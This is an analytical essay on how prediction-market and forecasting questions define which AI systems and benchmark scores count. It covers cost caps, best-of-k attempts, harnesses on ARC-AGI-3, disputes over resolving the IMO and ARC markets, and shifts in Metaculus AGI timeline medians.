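Before the 2025 contest, traders on Manifold argued about whether success on the 2024 problems could still count. AdamK wanted someone to test OpenAI's newer models on those problems. If a model that had never seen them reached gold within the time limit, he thought Yudkowsky and Christiano should declare the bet settled, "at least in spirit". Eric Neyman replied that the text required an AI built before the contest it was tested on. He could see no reading under which the market should resolve Yes if a new model succeeded on the 2024 problems but every model failed on the 2025 ones.

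AdamK's proposal had some appeal because an exam the system has never seen tests the same ability whatever its date. But someone would have had to check that neither the problems nor the solutions were in the training data, and people post solutions online almost immediately. Requiring the system to predate the exam avoids that check. Christiano agreed with Neyman and said he would judge only the 2025 contest.

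Another trader worried that one of the two men might admit he had lost under the exact terms of the bet but claim to have been right in spirit. A different critic, on Manifold, complained that the outcome would depend on "whether two random people think the eval was 'fair'", and preferred the separate market with explicit rules. Manifold had already cancelled a sweepstakes version of the market on the bet; the explanation on the site was that its criteria were "not really good enough" for that format. The play-money version kept the same wording.

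The two men's different deadlines didn't matter. When OpenAI announced its score, a commenter on Christiano's post thought it didn't yet meet the standards of the bet, but the market rose to 93%. Before the announcement, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, prediction markets had considered a gold that year unlikely. Christiano later confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and because he had bet against it, there was little reason to suspect him of reading the terms generously. The market resolved Yes.

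By contrast, Metaculus had not resolved its open-source question after the 2025 results, and its estimate was 15 August 2026. In the Lean community's chat, one participant noted that the new results had "no lean, no reproducability" and so missed two of the Grand Challenge's four criteria. Another suggested that the committee could relax both requirements. The Lean rule was meant to make results verifiable, and the IMO's own graders could now verify natural-language proofs. But the committee would have had to approve any rule change, and Buzzard had already called the project inactive.

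The real-money market could resolve Yes only if that project or the AIMO Prize recognised a winner. In Struct's record, No traded late at 99.9 cents on the dollar, even though two laboratories had reported gold-level scores. Anyone who had bought Yes based on the title was right about the mathematics, but Yes also required that recognition.

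## The AI Digest survey's rule on which systems count

In the yearly forecasting survey run by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, an AI system counts if it has no unfair advantage over people doing the same tasks. AI Digest needed one rule that would work for several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Questions about the Olympiad could use the time limit its organisers had set for people, but most AI benchmarks have no rules for human contestants.

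The first survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. They predicted the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, along with other indicators such as AI companies' revenue. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* directed people to the same questions on Manifold and Metaculus. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of resolving the questions, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He is also the final judge for the 2026 survey.

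### Parity with people

The 2025 rule appears under the heading "Which AI systems count?" in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a system solves a problem by changing the code so that it passes a set of tests. Any system counts if it operates within "realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the people in the survey's human comparison. It may use tools, scaffolding and other techniques that get more out of a finished model. It can't have a systematic advantage that the people lacked, such as internet access or a grader that checks several of its answers, or use more compute than the wages of a person who does the task equally well could buy.

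The organisers can also adjust or disqualify a score if the system saw test material in training and this substantially raised the score.

The rule doesn't require a system to be unified, so a bundle of specialist programs would qualify if it was cheap enough. It also doesn't limit how much work engineers put into a harness beforehand, because it compares only the cost of doing the task. Cost gives the organisers a unit of measurement, which the creator of the Pokémon market didn't have, but it is a poor measure of how much of the work the model did. An ordinary program that solved Pokémon's boulder puzzles would have lowered the cost of the run while taking over some of the model's work. The organisers could exclude such a program only by calling it an unfair advantage over human players.

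The 2026 version, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026*, counts other expenses, such as renting GPUs, on both sides. It also lets Lifland include a model released in 2026 but tested after the year ended, for example if its scaffolding was already available in 2026.

The largest addition is a method for working out what people would have cost. Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions and the system solves *m* of them. The organisers estimate what it would cost for a person to solve each question, including further attempts if people sometimes fail, and arrange the costs from lowest to highest as $c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n$. The system's budget for the whole benchmark is then

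$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i + (n-m)\,c_m$$

The first part is the human cost of the *m* cheapest questions. The second part is the cost of the most expensive of those *m* questions. It accounts for the questions that the system failed, since a person would have spent time on those too.

In an invented example, five questions have human costs of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $2,000. A system that solves the three cheapest has a budget of $1,200, which is the $600 total for those three plus $300 for each of the two unsolved questions. Solving the $400 question as well raises the budget to $1,400, and solving all five raises it to $3,000. A system that spends $1,500 is therefore over budget in the first two cases and within budget in the third.

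The method uses only the number of questions the system solves. If its three solutions included the $2,000 question and the two cheapest, people would have charged $2,300 for the same answers, but the budget would still be $1,200. This disadvantages a system that struggles with different questions than people do. But the organisers don't need to know which questions it solved, and companies often publish only a total score.

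They do need to know what the system cost, which companies often don't publish either. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a high score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists the score as 24% but marks it as unconfirmed because the cost was uncertain. The figure is a best guess based on interpolating between cost estimates for o3 and for people. So a system that goes over budget may still get credit for what it could have done within the budget, although the rule doesn't describe such an adjustment.

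The cap is also much tighter on short tasks. OSWorld consists of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts, and students took a median of about two minutes per task. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, the cap for a two-minute task would be one dollar. An agent that takes dozens of screenshots and generates reasoning about each one could easily cost more than that to run.

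### Best-of-k on each benchmark

Benchmark developers use PASS@k to mean best-of-k with an automatic grader, which checks all *k* answers and keeps the best. PASS@1 means a single answer. Whether the survey accepts PASS@k depends on what people doing the same work can learn about their answers before they commit to one.

| Question | Survey | Is PASS@k acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2025 | No | Engineers generally can't see the tests that will judge their code |
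| FrontierMath | 2025 | No | Mathematicians generally have to give one correct answer |
| Cybench | 2025 | Up to 10 attempts | Teams in hacking contests can usually resubmit, but not without limit |
| RE-Bench | 2025 | Yes | The human participants could also see their scores |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 2026 | No | Engineers generally have no score that confirms they have fixed a problem |
| METR time horizon | 2026 | No | Engineers don't have automatic grading of their solutions |

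Metaculus question 5121 also counts only the first answer on its programming test, but it has no such comparison with human working conditions.

While the survey was still open, Binksmith and colleagues used the rule to reject the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, because it was the best of five attempts. By their count, the best acceptable score was still about 70% in May 2025. Yet Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, gives 71.7% as the score at the time of the later forecasts. Some respondents also based their forecasts on a starting score of 72%. They were extrapolating from a score that wouldn't have counted, which may help explain why the median forecast was 88% when the year ended at 80.9%.

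RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a program run faster. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* accepts PASS@k, the best of k attempts, because the human participants could also measure how well they were doing. At the end of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result, 0.61 on a scale where 1 is the score of an engineer's reference solution. It made 128 separate half-hour attempts at each problem, and an automatic scorer picked the best one, at a cost of about $1,300. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, at a cost of about $1,500.

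Binksmith and colleagues accepted Claude's result because it cost less than human work of the same quality. But the margin was small, and they acknowledge that better engineers hired for a single long attempt might reach high scores for less money. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.39 for $1,500 and would probably fail this cost comparison, since the median expert did much better for that price.

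The reason for accepting PASS@k here is also weaker than it looks, because someone who watches a score for eight hours gets feedback on one piece of work, while Claude had 128 fresh starts. Without the cost cap, a developer could have made thousands of attempts. This judgment spread beyond the survey when another creator's market on Manifold copied the RE-Bench wording, including the acceptance of PASS@k.

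The limit of ten on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, is a compromise. The contests have different policies on resubmission, including waiting periods and points penalties, so the organisers made a "judgement call", according to Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025*.

### Three invented systems

Suppose a programming task takes a competent engineer eight hours at $100 an hour, with no other expenses and no risk of failure. A system that does the task equally well may then cost up to $800. The three systems below and their costs are also invented.

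| System | Within the $800 budget? | SWE-bench Verified rule | Cybench rule | RE-Bench rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt for $300 | Yes | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| One attempt for $5,000 | No | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| 50 attempts at $10 each, and an automatic grader picks the best | Yes, at $500 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

The $300 system could have any number of components. It might use one model to plan the work, another to write the code and a third to review it, as long as its total cost stays below $800 and the system has no access that the engineer lacked.

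The $5,000 system costs more than six times as much as the engineer. It might qualify on a harder task, since the organisers include the cost of failed human attempts. If only one engineer in eight succeeded, a client would pay for eight attempts on average, or $6,400, and the system would be cheaper. The same system could also qualify a year later, with no improvement in its abilities, because computing had become cheaper.

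The system that makes 50 attempts costs little to run, but on most benchmarks it gets information from the grader that an engineer wouldn't have. An engineer who produced 50 drafts would have to choose one to submit. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the system has a 92% chance of solving the task in 50 attempts and a 40% chance in the ten attempts allowed on Cybench.

If the system also had to choose without the grader, it would qualify under all three versions of the rule. A company could use it the same way on real work, where no answer key exists.

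### When the benchmark's owner chooses the harness

The clause can determine whether a reported score counts, but it can't require anyone to run a particular system. On some benchmarks, only the owner can run a system, or only the owner's results count for the question.

METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, meaning how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* includes the full clause and bars PASS@k. The clause permits scaffolding, but the answer comes from METR's measurements, so a developer's better harness can't improve the result unless METR tests it.

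The question resolves to the horizon's doubling time. To calculate it, the organisers take the models that set a record during the previous 12 months, plot the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fit a straight line. A change of harness partway through the year could therefore look like faster progress. For example, if the horizon grew eightfold over the year, it doubled three times, or about every four months. If a new harness also doubled the horizons of the last models, the growth would be sixteenfold and the doubling time nearer three months. That would change the answer on Manifold, where the options are half a month wide.

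OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests whether a model can solve research and engineering problems that held up work at OpenAI. The clause allows web browsing and any scaffolding that meets its conditions, but OpenAI decides what to test and publish. If it publishes no result in 2026, the question resolves as ambiguous.

Other markets on these benchmarks omit the clause. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* resolves to the longest horizon "as measured by METR", so METR sets the conditions. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* used the scores in AI companies' press releases, so each company could choose the harness for its own model. A question could instead rely on Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests many companies' models, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a significant upgrade to its scaffolding in February 2026, so scores from before and after aren't directly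 comparable. ARC Prize, which runs its own benchmarks, reports separate scores for different kinds of harness.

OSWorld's developers keep separate leaderboards for systems that see only screenshots and systems that also receive a structured description of what is on the screen. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* takes the best score "across any method", so systems may use the description. The Metaculus question about weakly general AI is stricter and allows its Atari player only visual inputs. According to Epoch AI, the organisers later revised the year-end score from 66.3% to 72.6%. Manifold resolved its market to the 70% to 80% range, which would have been wrong under the earlier figure.

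Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* argued about whose measurement should count. OpenAI had reported 32% for its o3-mini model with an internal harness, more than twice the score measured by Epoch AI, which OpenAI had commissioned to create the benchmark. A trader called bens argued that scores are meaningful only if every model takes the test in the same way. He compared OpenAI's result to that of a student who takes the SAT ten times, with unlimited time and the internet, and keeps only the best score. Another trader, Bayesian, replied that OpenAI's system had probably compared dozens of its own attempts without seeing the correct answer, which would be more like a student thinking for a very long time. He also argued that what mattered would increasingly be AI systems rather than the models inside them.

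The clause supports Bayesian's side, since it allows systems with scaffolding and names AI Digest as the source instead of Epoch AI. But bens had a good argument about measuring progress from one model to the next, because a different harness can hide or exaggerate the change. Neither trader discussed the cost cap, which could have been a more serious obstacle than the harness, since Bayesian suggested that companies might run as many as 10,000 copies of a model on a problem.

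The ban on PASS@k probably made more difference to the final answer. In late 2025, traders discussed an Epoch AI report in which all runs of current models combined had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems. The year's official result was 40.7%. Repeated attempts explain only part of the gap, because the combined figure also pooled different companies' models. The rule would allow a system built from all those models, but the system would have to choose one answer to each problem without knowing which was right.

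### The market on out-forecasting Metaculus

Jacob Pfau, a Manifold user, set far fewer limits in the market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community*. The market was about whether an AI system would make better predictions than the combined forecast of Metaculus users before 2026. It allowed "any amount of scaffolding", with no cap on running costs and no restriction on combining models.

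If nobody demonstrated such a system, and no negative result appeared in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to Pfau's own estimate of the probability that one engineer, working for four months, could fine-tune and scaffold a pre-2026 AI to beat the community on all of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. The measure was the mean Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04.

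The fallback limits human engineering but not running costs, the reverse of the AI Digest clause. It also changes the meaning of the market price, because a trader who expected no demonstration was predicting Pfau's opinion. If Pfau's credence was 60%, each Yes share would pay 0.6 mana. He had promised not to trade in the market, which was sensible because his opinion could set the payout. The price was 47% at one point while the market was open. Trading was due to end on 2 January 2026, and it is unclear how Pfau resolved the market.

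Scaffolding could have decided the outcome. Metaculus estimated from its autumn 2025 bot tournament that a good harness helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In May 2026, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus's comparison chart still showed AI approaching the community's accuracy and well behind the site's professional forecasters. The chart is some evidence against a Yes for pre-2026 AI, but it ranks models and doesn't show what an engineer could have built with them in four months.

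AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants that ended on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. People came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot and said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, including FutureSearch, which came fifth.

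Many of the best forecasting systems combine language models from several companies. The models investigate different parts of a question, gather data and debate the answer. It is unclear whether Liang's bot worked this way, or whether such techniques gave the AI entrants their advantage. A system of this kind would count under Pfau's wording, and also under the AI Digest clause if its costs were low enough.

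The cost cap would hardly matter in forecasting, because a prediction from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. PASS@k is impossible for a live forecast because the answer isn't known yet. A contest with hundreds of entrants allows a kind of best-of-k across developers, but three places in the top five are harder to attribute to luck than a single win.

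The Cup still wouldn't have met Pfau's main condition. It took place after his deadline, ranked bots against individual people rather than against the community's combined forecast, and used questions that resolved within about four months. Liang's 150 hours would fit easily into four months of full-time engineering, but he could use models from 2026.

The human baseline is also changing, because forecasters now use AI for research. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the startup Mantic, treats the company's AI as another professional whose predictions can improve his own. AI Digest partly avoids this problem by comparing systems with the specific people described in each question, such as the experts who attempted RE-Bench. Pfau's market had no fixed comparison group, so its standard would rise if Metaculus users forecast better with help from the same models.

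## ARC-AGI questions and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

A question writer who doesn't want to judge harnesses can make the question depend on a score that a benchmark's owner publishes. The owner's rules on tools, memory, cost and attempts then become part of the question, usually without appearing in its text. Several forecasting questions depend on published scores from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the newest of these benchmarks, 62.7% and 99.9%.

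The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of small coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of short turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains the scoring. If a player finishes a level in *a* actions, and the median person who finished it needed *h*, the score for the level is

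$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A player who needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one who needs ten times as many scores 1%. The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, although the printed formula allows about 132%. Later levels carry more weight, and no game's total can exceed 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer does not lower a model's score.

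### The rules behind a published score

ARC Prize keeps commercial models apart from systems that people build for the benchmark. Its verified leaderboard shows results from a "semi-private" set of puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to AI companies' servers to test their models. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, a commercial model qualifies if its API earns more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize runs each evaluation once and caps its cost at $10,000. By default the model gets no tools, and ARC Prize leaves web search off because searches could leak the puzzles.

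The yearly contest on the Kaggle platform has much tighter limits. Entries run offline, so they can't call a commercial model, and in 2025 each could use about $50 of computing. Teams must publish their code, and ARC Prize scores the final entries on a separate, fully private set.

Purpose-built systems that wrap a commercial model form a third group. Their developers mostly report their own scores on a community leaderboard, and ARC Prize verifies a few. A system submitted for verification may use the internet and outside APIs but can spend at most $10,000. In its 2025 results, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, with 37.6% at $2.20 a task. The best purpose-built system, which was based on Gemini 3 Pro and developed by the company Poetiq, scored 54% at $30 a task. In February 2026, a purpose-built system by Johan Land reached 72.9%. That result could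 have resolved a question about "any AI" passing 70% as Yes, but not a question about commercial models.

In practice the API marks the boundary between a model and a system. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model may use tools behind its API, where ARC Prize can't see them, and predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up behind the API too. ARC Prize treats a combination of a planner, a checker and a memory file as purpose-built if an outsider assembles it, but tests it as a model if an AI company puts it behind the API of a general product. Its treatment on the leaderboard therefore depends more on who sells it than on how the parts fit together, which an adjudicator applying a unity clause would have to examine.

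### Questions about ARC-AGI-2

Most ARC-AGI-2 questions are about the contest. A Polymarket question, which Struct reproduces, would resolve Yes if "any team" scored 85% on the private set by 3 November 2025 and ARC Prize confirmed it. Since the private set is for the contest, the question, read literally, would not have counted a commercial model that scored 90% on the semi-private set. This did not affect the outcome, because the winning team scored 24%.

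Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* was about the contest's top prize, so it correctly resolved No on 5 December 2025, even though Poetiq's system had a verified score of 54%. One trader wondered whether the organisers might reopen the contest for GPT-5.2, and another asked what commercial models had to do with the market. The market's price was a forecast of what a team could do offline with $50 of computing, which is easy to mistake for a forecast of what AI could do.

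Other forecasting sites were similarly specific. Good Judgment Open asked for the contest winner's accuracy, specified which leaderboard column to use, and excluded disqualified entries. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) used the contest's public leaderboard on a fixed date. Kalshi's contract was broader. Its title in the regulator's records, CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025), refers to "any AI model", which fits Opus 4.5 well but Poetiq's system less clearly.

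### What the harness keeps between moves

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every commercial model scored below 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* stated that the official leaderboard "will not use a harness", because scores from a harness with advice about the benchmark would measure the intelligence of the harness's designers. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness.

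A program still had to pass the model each picture and carry out its moves. ARC Prize used a minimal program and told the model that it was playing a game and should win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn.

In July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, OpenAI objected to what this program left out. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol writes private reasoning before each reply, and the program discarded this reasoning after every action. If the model worked out on turn 12 that a switch moves a wall on the other side of the grid, but didn't mention this in its reply, it had to work it out again on turn 13. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the program also dropped the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

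OpenAI changed two settings. With retained reasoning, each request refers to the previous response, and OpenAI's servers restore the model's private reasoning along with the rest of the conversation. On turn 13, the model then has the pictures, its moves, its replies and the thinking behind them. With compaction, a summary replaces older material when the conversation gets too long, much as in Gemini's Pokémon harness. Neither setting gives the model a program that plans moves or hints about the games.

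On the public games, the two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the higher score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games. The article also quotes ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general API settings that any customer can use. He thought parity between companies could be a problem, but an acceptable one if the settings and costs were clear.

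ARC Prize now calls its minimal set-up the Standard harness, and a set-up that uses a company's own context management the Provider Adapter harness. It tested Astra with both, at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
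|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Each headline figure is the best of six runs. This hardly matters for the Provider Adapter, where all six scores are close, but on the Standard harness only the three highest settings score above 50%.

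The bottom row is puzzling. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. Most of the gain would then have to come from compaction or some other difference between the two programs. The table isn't enough to tell, because it has no runs with only one of the two settings on.

### What each figure is evidence for

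ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter score to measure how well a model does with the context management its developer designed for it.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score. A footnote explains that the harness changes two settings to better match real-world use and doesn't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But the announcement's table lists this score next to Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, which both come from ARC Prize's minimal set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI's July experiment supports this criticism because it showed how much the same two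 settings had helped Sol.

The Next Web also argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This argument is less convincing, because any customer can switch on the two settings and OpenAI uses them in its own products. People who took the test could also remember their thinking from one move to the next, whereas the Standard harness takes that memory away from a model and gives it a notepad, which people didn't have.

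The higher score is therefore better evidence of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game. The lower score is better for ranking companies' models, at least until ARC Prize tests rival models with their own adapters.

### Questions about ARC-AGI-3

Three Manifold markets about ARC-AGI-3 were open before Astra's release. *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* uses ARC Prize's verified leaderboard and excludes unverified claims. It doesn't name a harness, but Astra passed 50% with both harnesses, and ARC Prize published both scores on the same day. In June, traders gave a 52% chance that a model would reach 50% before 2027.

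A trader who had bet against this could still object that Astra's runs cost too much. The cheapest of the twelve cost $17,332, well over the $10,000 limit in the testing policy, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, according to its notes, shows only systems below that amount. The objection is weak, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and announced that it would report both kinds of score on the leaderboard. But a benchmark owner's practice can differ from its published rule, and the market's text doesn't specify which prevails.

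OpenAI's o3 already had two scores at different costs in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within the $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. A Manifold market on reaching 85% had a cost restriction "roughly in line with" that limit, so a commenter thought the higher score didn't count. By contrast, the title of Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) mentions no budget.

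The creator of Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* worried more about harnesses. The market also uses the verified leaderboard, but in April the creator noticed that Opus 4.6 had scored about 80% on the public games with a fairly simple third-party harness. If such results counted, the market would become a race to submit a harness for verification. The creator was inclined to count only "relatively 'plain'" language models, but admitted arguing the opposite in an earlier market. One trader replied that nobody could define scaffolding objectively. Another suggested relying entirely on the leaderboard, since ARC Prize didn't intend to test specialised scaffolds.

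This argument is unnecessary for Astra, because OpenAI made the model and even its Standard score is above 50%. If the Standard score had been 45%, the question's creator would have had to decide whether a model with its developer's own adapter still counts as a plain model. The earlier comments concerned third-party scaffolds, so they wouldn't have settled this.

The two scores matter most for Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* It resolves Yes if a model "scores at or above" the human baseline, as evaluated by the benchmark's creators. The text doesn't mention a harness or a leaderboard. One trader listed the absence of harnesses among the reasons the test was so hard. The market's price was 16% at one point.

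ARC Prize's original report defined the baseline as a score of 100%. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are both below it, the second by a tenth of a point. Yet ARC Prize says that Astra surpassed the baseline in action efficiency, because it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the adapter run at maximum effort. That run's total score was 98.6%.

An adjudicator could defend either answer. The word "scores" favours No, but the market leaves the evaluation to ARC Prize, which has said that Astra surpassed people. Yes seems the better reading, since it would be strange to overrule the benchmark's creators on a point the text assigns to them. Someone who thinks only the Standard harness counts would disagree, and the text does not rule out that view. It is unclear whether traders disputed any of the three markets after Astra's release.

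The last row of the table below is an invented question, added to show what happens when a threshold falls between the two scores.

| Question | Whose score counts | Outcome with 62.7% | Outcome with 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a model reaches 50% | Verified leaderboard | Reached | Reached |
| Which lab reaches 50% first | Verified leaderboard | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Above human in 2026 | Benchmark's creators | Not met | Open to dispute, probably Yes |
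| Illustration: a model reaches 80% in 2026 | Verified leaderboard, no harness named | Not met | Met |

In the invented case, a trader holding Yes would argue that 99.9% is a verified score on the leaderboard, which is all the text requires. A trader holding No would reply that it is the Standard harness that continues the leaderboard as it was when the question opened. The Yes argument fits the wording better, because "a model reaches 80%" normally means that one qualifying result is enough. But if the question had opened in April, the No trader would have been right to expect a test without company-specific arrangements.

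### When the owner changes the rules

Because these markets rely on ARC Prize, they avoid disputes about whether a run happened, whether anyone helped the model during it, and what score it deserved. The creator of the Pokémon market had to settle these questions from streams and other people's reports. But ARC Prize designs its rules to measure progress towards AGI and has no duty to keep them fixed for people who have bet on the results.

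In April 2026 ARC Prize changed how it scores ARC-AGI-3. It changed the baseline for each level from the second-best person to the median person, and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a good reason for changing the baseline. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the lowest number of actions, however well someone played afterwards.

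ARC Prize estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to both human and AI scores. The effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best person needed 40 actions and the median person needed 50, a model that needs 50 would have scored 64% under the old rule and now scores 100%. The average effect on April's weak models therefore poorly predicts the effect on a strong model near a threshold.

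The creator of the market on reaching 50% was "pretty annoyed". People had traded on the original meaning of the leaderboard, and the creator would have preferred to apply the original scoring. But ARC Prize doesn't publish the detailed results on its hidden games needed to recalculate the scores, so the creator adopted the new, more generous rules. In the market on beating humans, one trader sold when the baseline changed, though they still thought No was likely.

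Adding a harness disrupted the questions less than the April rescoring did, because ARC Prize still publishes the Standard score, which adjudicators can use to preserve a question's original meaning. After the rescoring, no one outside ARC Prize could use the old measure.

An owner can also change the conditions for an award. A Manifold market asks whether ARC Prize will award any part of its Grand Prize before 2027. When the market opened, the prize was for an open-source system that scored at least 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. But 2026 is the last year of that contest, and according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize will go to the top score. A top score of 40% could now resolve the market as Yes if only the award counts, but not if the 85% threshold still applies.

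Question writers can reduce these risks by naming the harness, the set of puzzles and the date of the scoring rules, and by stating what happens if the owner stops publishing that figure. Adding "on the Standard harness" to the invented 80% question would have been enough. But a writer in April 2026 would have had little reason to add it, because ARC Prize was then saying that its official leaderboard would use no harness.

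## How the wording moves the forecasts

Wording can change a forecast long before the question resolves, because careful forecasters read the criteria and adjust for them. The two Metaculus AGI questions have the longest records, and both contain a unity clause. Their community medians have moved in both directions.

| When | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2023 | October 2025 | |
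| Probably 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| End of December 2024 | October 2026 | |
| February 2025 or a little earlier | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Probably late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The earliest date comes from Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, whose creator noted the Metaculus median when opening the market. Anthony's question on weakly general AI had 1,581 forecasters at the end of 2024. Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,741 forecasters by August 2025. The 2026 medians come from Metaculus's own lists of questions.

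From the end of 2024 to July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 22 months later, even though AI models improved a great deal. Much of that shift may reflect the 19 months that passed without a qualifying system. If forecasters think an event has the same chance of happening every month, their median date moves one month later for each month in which it doesn't happen. For example, a constant chance of about 2.8% a month keeps the median two years away. The median was 21 months away at the end of 2024, about 24 months away in October 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026.

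So forecasters hardly changed how long they expected to wait. We need to explain why better models didn't shorten the expected wait, and why it then fell, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, to about ten months.

### Why the wait stayed at two years

Some forecasters took the unity clause into account. On Manifold, one trader bet 500 mana against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. Another claimed that AI had met every requirement except the Turing test, which they considered trivial, and unification, which they called "somewhat subjective". A third replied that no system had yet solved *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required degree.

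The bet is weaker evidence than it looks because a system that did not meet the Metaculus question's unity clause could have qualified. The market linked to that question, but the market's creator planned to resolve it Yes if he considered a system to be weak AGI and most industry experts agreed.

The clause is also unlikely to have kept the wait constant. In 2020 the best language model and the best Atari player were separate programs, so requiring one system excluded almost everything. By 2025 a single model could read exam pages, hold a conversation and play games through a harness. This made the clause easier to satisfy, which should have brought the median closer. Forecasters might have thought the opposite after watching language models struggle through Pokémon with purpose-built tools, but then their doubt was about the game rather than the clause.

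The timing fits the Atari explanation fairly well. In Mollick's February 2026 tally, only *Montezuma's Revenge* remained, and in September Krug posted his video of Astra playing it. By late October, the median was almost a year earlier than in July.

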